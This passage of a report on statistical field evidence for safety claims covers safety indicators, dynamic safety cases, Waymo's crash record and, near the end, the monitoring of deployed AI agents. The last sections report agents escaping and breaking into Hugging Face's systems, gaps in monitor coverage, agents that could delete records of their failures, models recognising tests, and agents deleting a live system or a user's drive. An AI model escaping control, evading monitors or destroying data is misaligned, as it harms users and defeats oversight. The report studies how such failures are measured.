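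The operator can separate the two effects by repeating the test with planted failures whenever the reporting system changes, then dividing each month's count by that month's ascertainment probability. Outsiders usually can't do this, but they can compare severe and minor failures. Severe failures are harder to overlook, so if minor reports double while severe ones stay level, better detection is more likely the cause. If both double while use stays the same, the system has probably become more dangerous.

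## Safety performance indicators and safety cases updated from the field

The example agent's developer now has many numbers to watch, including failure counts, near misses, audit results and the mix of tasks. A safety performance indicator (SPI) ties one such number to one claim, so everyone knows in advance what a bad reading would mean.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold that is tied to a claim in a safety case. Other measures are only key performance indicators (KPIs). Smooth cornering, for instance, matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. The rate at which a camera misses pedestrians is also only a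 KPI until someone works out how many misses the car's other sensors can make up for.

Under this definition, a breach of the threshold means that the claim is false. But Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false when its SPI hasn't breached the threshold.

When events are rare, a breach of the threshold doesn't necessarily show that the true rate is too high. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. If one car has such an incident, the developer has to check the whole fleet's record to see whether the budget allows it. Fleet counts also vary by chance. If the agent's threshold were ten serious failures a month, an agent that averaged exactly ten would exceed it in 42% of months. For failure rates, it therefore seems better to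 set the threshold on a measure of evidence, such as an e-value, than on the raw count.

### Indicators from outcomes to assumptions

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators are meant to warn of harm before it happens. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, give example measures for an aircraft that lands itself. The outcome measure is the number of landings per 10,000 that touch down short of the runway. A behaviour measure is how often the aircraft is outside its permitted position or angle as it raises its nose before touchdown. At the component level, they measure how accurately the vision system estimates the aircraft's position.

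The assumptions behind a safety argument need indicators too. Rushby, in *Safety Cases for Adaptive Systems*, argues against monitoring a component's own requirements, because a component seldom violates them even when the whole system is in a bad state. He prefers to monitor the argument's assumptions, though some are hard to sense. In one of his examples, a Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth in 2005. Its software had ignored a broken accelerometer for four years but started using it again when another one failed.

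The example agent could have these four indicators:

| Level | Indicator | Claim | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Recorded serious failures | Fewer than 1 task in 100,000 ends in a serious failure | The alarm test reaches its threshold |
| Behaviour | Wrong payments the agent attempts | At most 54 per million tasks | An e-value of 20 against this rate |
| Component | Planted wrong payments that get past the automatic check | The check misses at most 1 in 540 | One miss in 2,000 |
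| Assumption | Payments as a share of tasks | The operating record reflects current use | More than 1.5% |

If the check misses one of the 2,000 planted payments, the test no longer supports with 97.5% confidence the claim that the check misses at most 1 in 540, though it doesn't prove the claim false. The developer then has to plant more payments or state a weaker claim.

### Safety cases connected to live data

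Safety cases are hard to keep up to date by hand. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a ripple effect, in which one change requires many others because the requirements, arguments and evidence depend on one another. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021) reported that companies still updated their safety cases manually, which was expensive and led to errors.

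*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed connecting the safety case to monitoring data through rules. When the data meet a stated condition, a rule changes part of the argument or assigns an engineer to review it.

In Denney, Menzies and Pai's design, software colours each claim green, orange or red. Their strict rule turns a claim red if any of its supporting claims is red, while their permissive rule doesn't turn it red as long as any of them is green. Only the strict rule makes sense for a claim that needs all of its supporting claims to be true.

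Their rule for thresholds has a similar weakness. Suppose engineers expect 10 precursor events per million tasks and see 20 in the next million. They pool the data, raise their estimate to 15 per million, and use 15 as the next threshold. The thresholds would therefore keep loosening for a system that gets steadily worse. The safeguard is a fixed target for the accident rate. The operator has to stop if the estimated rate exceeds it.

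*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an invented example of an aircraft that steers itself along the ground. A backup should switch off the neural network when the network loses track of the aircraft's position, and it did so in 24 of 32 flight tests. Operators then relax the backup to save time on the runway, and it fails in 4 of 10 uses. Pooling these uses with the flight tests lowers the backup's estimated reliability from 75% to 71%. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations. When operators also relax the emergency brakes, it rises to 24 per 100,000, which breaches the safety target although no aircraft has left the runway.

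Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening practical drift. It is the best argument for a dynamic safety case, because a count of accidents would not reveal it. But ten uses are too few to detect it reliably. A backup that still worked 75% of the time would have a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten uses, and a 47% chance of exceeding Denney and Pai's threshold of two failures.

They have built a preliminary version into AdvoCATE, a NASA tool for writing safety cases. This version imports data from simulations or sensors and shows in green or red whether each indicator meets its threshold. It passes on the best estimates without their uncertainty. The paper gives no results from aircraft in service.

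There is little evidence that dynamic safety cases prevent accidents. Ten years after the idea appeared, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues still found few practical applications (*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, 2025). The evidence for ordinary safety cases isn't strong either. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues favour safety cases, but acknowledge in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

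### An update rule for the example agent

The developer can combine the methods described so far into one rule, written down before release.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 task in 100,000 ends in a serious failure |
| Scope | The current model, prompts, tools and safeguards, with payments at most 1.5% of tasks |
| Supporting test | An e-value that bets on 0.3 times the limit, with a threshold of 40 |
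| Alarm test | A Shiryaev-Roberts detector that bets on five times the limit |
| Ascertainment audit | 200 planted failures per version, counting those that staff record within 30 days |

The supporting test counts a task only once it is 30 days old, but counts a failure as soon as someone reports it. If staff again record 190 of the 200 planted failures, the audit shows that they catch at least 91% of failures, so the test compares the recorded failure rate with 9.1 per million instead of 10. The test and the audit each have a 2.5% chance of error, so for each version the operator has at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the average rate so far is below the limit.

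The results lead to one of four actions, and the strictest one that applies takes priority.

| Action | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | The e-value is at least 40 today | Renew the claim for a month and accept new customers |
| Hold | The e-value is below 40, or the audit is out of date | Serve existing customers and tell them that field data do not yet support the claim |
| Restrict | The alarm reaches 1 million, the developer retrains the model, or use moves outside the scope | A person approves every payment and deletion |
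| Withdraw | The alarm reaches 12 million | Tell customers that the claim no longer stands and stop unsupervised work |

After a long clean period, the alarm stands at 25,000. Three failures within about a day raise it to 1 million, and five within about a day and a half raise it to 12 million. An agent exactly at its limit would trigger a false restriction at most about once a month on average, and a false withdrawal at most once a year. Restrictions start automatically, but a reviewer outside the development team must approve every extension and the end of every restriction. If one cause can produce many failures, the developer also needs the batch corrections described earlier.

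**An ordinary month.** At the end of the second month, the first month's million tasks are old enough to count. With no serious failures reported, the e-value passed 40 on about day 47 and is now 584, so the operator extends the claim. The upper bound on the average failure rate is now 5.8 per million. If the failure rate of each type of task stays the same, payments could grow to 1.7% of tasks before the bound reached the limit, so the scope of 1.5% leaves a small margin.

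**A month with one failure.** In the third month, the agent pays one wrong account. By the end of the month, two million tasks are old enough to count, the e-value is about 100,000, and the alarm has risen only to 125,000. The operator extends the claim again but still investigates the failure. Suppose the developer then makes the small code fix described earlier, which can add at most 5 failures per million. The bound on the old rate is 3.8 per million, so the combined bound is 8.8 and the record remains usable. A month earlier, the combined bound would have been 10.8, just above the limit.

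In the fourth month, the developer retrains the model, so the old record no longer counts and a person has to approve every payment and deletion. Payments make up 1% of tasks, so they alone require about 330 approvals a day. If a reviewer stops a mistake, it still counts as a failure of the agent. If payments and deletions are the only tasks that can do serious harm, the operator no longer has to wait 30 days for complaints. After a new audit, this time of the reviewers, the e-value could reach 40 after 579,000 clean tasks, or 17 days.

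An agent that receives a new model every week would never pass, so it would stay restricted permanently. The developer therefore has to choose between frequent retraining and a claim supported by field data. The 5% error limit also applies to each version separately, so the chance of at least one wrong pass grows with every new version.

The rule delays extensions for agents that are only moderately safe. An agent whose failure rate is a tenth of its limit has about a 93% chance of an extension at the end of the second month. At half the limit, the chance is about 15%, and the typical wait is around half a year.

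### Updating the case or rewriting the claim

A safety case that nobody updates can become a formality. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues cite the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, after which a review criticised safety cases that had turned into paperwork. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney says the case should be "an active document". He and his colleagues describe the traditional view that an argument was invalid to begin with if it needs changes after release.

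Both views have some merit, because updating the evidence for a claim is different from updating the claim. Suppose the agent has 12 serious failures in a month, and its developer then removes six from the count by deciding that wrong payments are not serious if the bank returns the money. The developer could also count each step as a task, which would make the failure rate look ten times lower if the agent takes ten steps per task.

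A developer can change the claimed limit after seeing the data, because a confidence sequence covers every possible limit at once. One who finds 1 in 100,000 too ambitious can honestly announce 1 in 50,000 if the current bound supports it. This guarantee does not extend to a definition of failure chosen after seeing the failures, so a developer who changes the definition should start a new count and keep publishing the old one. Denney and Pai take a similar position in their taxiing example. The operators relaxed the backup, but the indicator had to keep using the original requirement because it would otherwise have hidden the drift.

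### Who should set the thresholds

Developers know their systems best, which matters because a sensible threshold for one component depends on the rest of the system, as Koopman and Kane's camera example shows. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, recommends that companies tailor their indicators to their own operations, while regulators need indicators that apply generally and leave no room for interpretation.

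It seems best for a regulator or customer to set the limit on serious failures, and for the developer to derive the lower thresholds and publish the calculation. Even specialists can get this step wrong. Denney and Pai set a target of one sideways runway excursion per million taxi operations, but allow one per 100,000 operations in conditions that make up 10% of the total. Excursions in those conditions alone could then reach the overall target. If ten such sets of conditions each had the same allowance, the total would be ten times the target.

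### Hazards that no indicator covers

Indicators chosen in advance reflect the hazards people anticipated. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe robotaxis in San Francisco that got in the way of emergency crews, often because the car had stopped when it couldn't handle the situation safely. Stopping reduced the risk of a crash, so the number of collisions could have fallen while the cars delayed fire engines.

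Ratiu and colleagues respond to the objection that no set of SPIs can be sufficient in an open environment by proposing meta-SPIs, which monitor how well the other indicators work. One detects losses that were not preceded by a breach of any lower-level indicator. Others detect breaches without a known cause, new breaches that occur before engineers have analysed the previous ones, and breaches that continue after a fix.

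A meta-SPI can show that the developer has missed a hazard, but usually only after the hazard has caused harm. Open-ended audits may find it sooner. For example, if the agent sometimes sends one customer's documents to another, none of the four indicators in the earlier table would detect it. Reviewers who check random tasks could, if they are asked to note any harm they see, including kinds not on the list.

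### What regulators require after release

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written post-market monitoring plan. Under the postponement described earlier, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. An agent that handles invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

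UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. The manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents in service, have a process for correcting safety gaps that appear after cars are on the road, and report critical incidents to the approval authority.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI agree on future changes with it in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe each planned change, explain how it will be developed and tested, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application, though other significant changes still need one.

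The FDA's plans come closest to the agent's update rule, because the maker commits to tests and acceptance criteria before seeing the results, which makes it harder to rewrite a claim to fit the data. However, none of these three sets of rules prescribes a method for turning field data into a bound on the failure rate, so a company could comply and still be unable to say how often its system fails.

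## The record of driverless cars

Waymo publishes data on its driverless taxis' crashes and mileage, so outsiders can test its record. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five American cities with nobody at the wheel. It compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
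|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. The intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate. Waymo's results for each city confirm the total of three serious crashes, with two in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

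### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The method comes from a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, and human crashes from state police records. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone involved reports an injury, and as a serious crash if police record an incapacitating injury or a death.

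Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile would therefore make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

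Waymo adjusts the human crash rates upward in two ways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo increases the human injury crash rate by about 47%. It makes no such correction for serious crashes or those in which an airbag deploys. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), this raised the human rates by 18% to 29% when the company introduced it in October 2024.

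Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious crashes and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The latest data show the same reduction at intersections, with 15 injury crashes where 404 were expected. There were seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and nine with cyclists, compared with an expected 65. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. A driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

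### The e-value for serious crashes

The hypothesis to reject is that Waymo's cars have serious crashes at least as often as human drivers do. With a bet that their rate is half the human rate, 3 crashes and 57.9 expected, the e-value is

E = 0.5³ · e^(0.5 × 57.9) ≈ 500 billion

This is far above the required 20. The March 2026 edition, with 220.6 million miles and 3 crashes against 50.4 expected, gives an e-value of 11 billion. Strictly, an analyst should have chosen the bet before seeing any data, but the choice doesn't change the conclusion, because spreading the capital evenly over every rate below the human one gives an even larger e-value.

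Waymo has published at least ten editions of these results since September 2024, each with ordinary 95% intervals, which are designed for a single look at the data. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers, at least one of ten evenly spaced looks would show a spurious difference about 19% of the time. Repeated publication isn't a serious problem for this result, because an anytime-valid bound with the same bet still puts the reduction in serious crashes at 82% or more, compared with 87% for an ordinary one-sided bound.

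The number of miles needed depends on the type of crash. In 2024, NBC Bay Area reported that transport experts thought it might be too early for firm conclusions after 22 million miles. They were right about serious crashes, because human drivers would have had only four or five over that distance. Even if there had been none, a bet on half the human rate would have given an e-value of about 10. But the first edition of Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* reported five airbag crashes where 31 were expected, which gives an e-value of about 170,000 with the same bet.

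The current e-value for serious crashes would still exceed 20 if the true human rate were a fifth of Waymo's estimate, or if Waymo's cars had actually had 37 serious crashes. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation for the difference. But this conclusion applies only to the average over all these miles, and the size of the improvement depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with.

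### Which human drivers?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the crashes to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name.

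That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. This figure weights each city by its human traffic; weighting by Waymo's miles instead gives 67%. The judgements are subjective, but this method does not require estimating how many crashes people leave unreported.

The two sources' human injury rates, in crashed vehicles per million miles, are close in two cities and far apart in San Francisco.

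| City | Teoh and colleagues | The same rate, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis drive, so some of the gap is probably real. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo says human drivers would have had. If Waymo's benchmark there were 1.87 instead of 6.71, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 71% instead of 82%. If its benchmark for serious crashes in San Francisco were too high by the same factor, the e-value for them would fall to about 4 million. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than the human average, but the 82% figure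 for injury crashes is less certain.

Both benchmarks include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that being safer than this group does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent car models.

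Empty taxis also lower the injury figures. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, and those crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty seats therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

### Deaths are still too few to compare

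Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on the non-motorway roads of the same four urban areas. At that rate, six of Waymo's vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over its 271.3 million miles.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes but includes them in its serious category, so the confirmed number is at most three. It is at least one, because in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. With a bet on 0.3 times the human rate, the e-value is 19.7 for one fatal crash, 5.9 for two and 1.8 for three, all below 20. If there have been three, reaching 20 would take about 157 million more miles without another, or nine months at Waymo's recent pace.

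Even an e-value above 20 would be weak support, because the human rate is probably too high for Waymo's roads. About a fifth of the human crashes in the IIHS data, but none of Waymo's, were on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, where crashes are more often fatal. The IIHS rate, 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, is also about twice the national death rate that RAND used, so using it would cut RAND's 275 million miles by about half. Because one rate counts vehicles and the other counts deaths, an analyst has to choose between them before looking at Waymo's record.

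Waymo says it will report fatal crashes separately once it has driven enough miles to detect a difference. Until then, it cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it took the place of the driver who started them, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. With an anytime-valid test, Waymo could publish its count of fatal crashes every quarter instead of waiting.

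### Software versions, new cities and motorways

The 271.3 million miles combine many software releases. Waymo argues that this is justified because recent miles dominate the total and dividing the data would make differences harder to detect. It adds that researchers who study features such as automatic braking often pool data from several manufacturers. Recent miles do dominate the total. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) counts 127 million miles up to September 2025, so more than half of the current distance dates from the nine months after that.

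The fleet is now large enough to test shorter periods for serious crashes. Between the March and June 2026 editions, Waymo drove 50.7 million miles and its total number of serious crashes stayed at three. Human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over the same distance. A test of that quarter alone, with the date and a bet on half the human rate chosen in advance, would give an e-value of about 220. A single release would need 28 million miles without a serious crash to reach an e-value of 20, and the fleet now drives that far in about seven weeks.

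Data for the most recent quarter are also the most likely to be incomplete. Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report, and if it can't get the report before publication, it marks the crash as "unknown". The e-value for the quarter would stay above 20 even if up to three of these unknown crashes turned out to be serious. Publishing the number of unknown crashes next to the headline figure would let readers check whether there are more than three.

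A claim about every city needs an e-value of 20 in each one. With the same bet, Los Angeles has about 150 and Phoenix 58, but Austin has 6 and Atlanta 2.6. Neither Austin nor Atlanta has had a serious crash, but Waymo has driven too few miles there to reach 20. Its benchmarks also exclude motorways, where it has few miles so far. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) similarly point out that the roads are all urban and mapped in advance. These results don't show how the cars would perform in snow, since none of the five cities gets much.

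### Waymo as the source of its own data

Waymo supplies the mileage, classifies the crashes and calculates the results. Other researchers can reproduce the calculations from the data it offers for download, and NHTSA can investigate missing crash reports. The mileage is harder to check, and Teoh and colleagues also had to use Waymo's mileage figures. The e-value for serious crashes would fall below 20 only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than fivefold, which seems very unlikely.

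A more realistic concern is that methods might be changed after the results are known. In October 2024, after comments from two outside readers, Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to its record. In the same edition it introduced the location adjustment, which made its cars look better. In 2025 it stopped comparing crashes with only property damage, because NHTSA's new reporting thresholds no longer matched any human data. Waymo's study of its first 7.1 million miles had already found this comparison inconclusive.

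The human benchmark also changed between the last two editions. Waymo's March figures imply that human drivers would have had 9.5 serious crashes over its Phoenix mileage. The June figures imply the same number, although its cars had driven 11.6 million more miles there. Waymo must therefore have lowered the benchmark for earlier miles as well, which makes its cars compare less favorably with human drivers.

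These changes seem reasonable, and some are unfavorable to Waymo. Waymo's downloads also keep the unadjusted city benchmarks alongside the adjusted ones, though keeping every earlier definition for which data exist would be even better.

### Companies that do not publish their mileage

Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most of Waymo's competitors because they lack usable mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues found 32 driverless crashes by Cruise in San Francisco that people might have reported to the police. Human drivers, at 2.4 such crashes per million miles, would have that many in about 13 million miles. Cruise's rate could therefore be half the human rate or twice it, depending on whether its cars drove about 26 million miles there or 6.5 million. The study also includes 53 reported crashes of all kinds by Zoox, another robotaxi company, again without usable mileage.

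The crash reports have gaps too. Companies can redact the description of a crash, sometimes completely, and the data do not distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only gives it advice. The reports include any crash within 30 seconds of automated driving but have no separate entry for who or what was in control at impact. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require companies to report their mileage by month, place and type of operation, and to describe damage and injuries in the same standard terms as other crash databases.

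## Field evidence on general-purpose AI models

Waymo's record is easy to use because miles are a consistent unit of driving and the fleet drives for years. Developers of general-purpose AI models can observe far more use, so they can measure frequent failures precisely. For example, if reviewers find that a chatbot refused 100 of 10,000 randomly chosen harmless requests, the true refusal rate for such requests is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. Rare failures are harder to measure because tasks vary widely in length and stakes and developers replace their models quickly.

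### What counts as one task

AI tasks range from questions a chatbot answers in seconds to projects an agent may work on for days. Suppose the example agent's tasks take ten minutes each and it fails in 1 of 100,000. A two-day task is 288 times as long, so if the risk per minute is constant, the agent would fail in about 1 of 350 such tasks. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. If customers' tasks grew at that pace, the failure rate per task would rise eightfold in a year even if the rate per hour stayed the same.

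Counting hours instead of tasks doesn't fully solve this, because steps that are each permitted can still be harmful together. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. The company also recommends that tests match the mix and length of tasks in real use. By the same reasoning, an incident-free record on ten-minute tasks is weak evidence of safety on two-day tasks.

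Tasks vary in stakes as much as in length. If 1 task in 20,000 gives the agent enough access to shut down a customer's business, 2,000,000 tasks without a failure include only about 100 of that kind. Those 100 tasks support a failure-rate limit of about 3% for such tasks. A developer should therefore state and test separate limits for tasks with different lengths and levels of access.

### Sixty days per model

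Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 sixty days later. A model that completes 1,000,000 tasks a month would complete 2,000,000 in that time. Even if none of them failed, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 1.5 per million tasks. If failures take up to 30 days to come to light, only the first month's tasks count by then, and the lowest possible limit is 3 per million.

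Under the update rule described earlier, field data would support the claim for only about 13 days before the new model arrived, because even with no failures the example agent's e-value didn't pass 40 until about day 47. Customers can stay with the old model for as long as the developer offers it. If they switch, the developer has to justify applying the old model's record to the new one, which is difficult after retraining.

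Data from a heavily used model can support a much lower limit on the failure rate per task. At 100 million tasks a day, 60 days without a failure support a limit of 0.5 failures per billion tasks. But if use stays the same, the next model will handle another 6 billion tasks in 60 days, and at that limit three of them would fail. The example agent's 2,000,000 tasks without a failure also allow for three failures in the next 60 days. However many tasks a model handles, 60 days without a failure support a limit of only three failures per 60 days, or about 18 a year.

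### What developers report from deployment

OpenAI has published some figures from its own use of coding agents. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, by March 2026 a monitor had analysed tens of millions of the agents' work sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI was deliberately trying to provoke failures, and none triggered the most severe alert. If there were 20 million sessions, about 1 in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert, and the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe alerts is about 1 in 7 million.

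That bound applies to alerts, and the rate of severe failures could be much higher. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic.

The figures also describe only coding work. The attack on Hugging Face in July began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company was not running monitors for misaligned behaviour during them. Data from coding sessions, even with no incidents, could not have shown how agents behaved in those evaluations.

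Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a three-week exercise at OpenAI by one employee from each of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. One of its aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored as of 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the estimate as roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. If the unmonitored traffic is like the rest, 75% coverage raises an upper bound on the failure rate by only a third compared with full coverage. But if a quarter of tasks are unmonitored and agents fail in 1 of 1,000 of them, the overall rate is 250 per million even if the monitored tasks have no failures.

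OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that monitoring covers "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools. "Most" is too vague to use in a calculation, so a percentage would be more helpful.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of monitoring. The first is a set of classifiers that take little compute and check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. The second is an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent work. The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers did not flag. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier training runs and internal coding traffic go straight to the reviewer.

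OpenAI can use the random sample to estimate what the classifiers miss, because each missed case in the sample represents about 20 in the full traffic. If the reviewer finds none in 50,000 sampled sessions, then per million sessions, the classifiers miss at most 60 cases that the reviewer would have recognised. The sample can't reveal cases that the reviewer also misses, so OpenAI would need planted failures or human audits to estimate those.

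OpenAI has also replayed the July attack with its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, the monitors detected a real escape within 15 minutes. These results are encouraging, but two detections out of two are consistent with a detection rate as low as 22%. The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it improved the monitors.

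OpenAI uses AI models to search old ChatGPT conversations, if the user's settings allow it, for points where the user's mood worsened. Conversations where this happens are about twice as likely as others to contain misaligned behaviour. The search is a good way to find problems, but counting only what it finds would greatly underestimate the total. For example, if mood worsens in 5% of conversations, those conversations contain less than 10% of the misaligned behaviour.

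### How deployment data enter safety documents

A developer publishes a system card with each new model, usually before the public has used it, so deployment figures in the card have to come from internal use, early testers or older models. Later reports can include data from the model's public use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. If a model's successor came out after 60 days, the model would no longer be the newest by the time of that check. OpenAI also has to revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk. This requirement seems more useful than the six-month check for short-lived models.

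OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models in external use and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. The internal cases matter because the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment.

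Some of the proposals would still improve field evidence if developers applied them after release. Tamper-proof transcripts would stop an agent from deleting the record of its own failure. The guidelines also recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and blocking further progress if the rate crosses set thresholds. These thresholds work like safety performance indicators, because a breach undermines the claim that test results predict behaviour in use.

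Field incidents can also lead to better tests. OpenAI built evaluations from failures it had seen in internal use, and found that improving scores on them led to safer behaviour in deployment. According to the blog thezvi, this works only if developers find the underlying problem, because if they keep patching individual cases, the problem remains and may cause something worse later. A good score on past failures also doesn't bound the rate of new kinds of failure.

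### Reports of scheming in public posts

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for evidence outside the companies. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals and also count related behaviour, such as ignoring instructions. From October 2025 to March 2026, they collected 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a chat. Language models narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports, and then to 698 separate incidents with credible evidence. About three-quarters received the lowest qualifying score, 5 out of 9, and none received a 9.

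The monthly count rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while possible reports rose by a factor of only 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that models may have become more inclined to scheme, but that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could also explain the rise. They can't calculate a failure rate because they don't know how many interactions took place. If agents completed 1 billion tasks in the last month, for example, the rate would be 0.3 per million had users posted every incident, and 319 per million had they posted 1 in 1,000.

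The posts are better evidence that certain failures occur at all. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a live system that held two and a half years of student submissions. In another, an agent told to clear a cache erased a user's entire drive. These agents may have misunderstood their instructions rather than schemed, but either incident would count as a serious failure for the example agent. The study found no catastrophic incidents.

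The published figures differ in what they can be divided by:

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from OpenAI's coding agents | About 1,000 moderate, none at the highest severity | Tens of millions of sessions |
| OpenAI's monitoring coverage in July 2026 | 75% to 94% of the traffic | Internal agent traffic, as a share rather than a count |
| Misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations where mood worsened | About twice the usual rate | Other conversations, which gives a ratio rather than a rate |
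| Incidents of scheming and related behaviour on X | 698 | Unknown number of interactions |

### When behaviour depends on the situation

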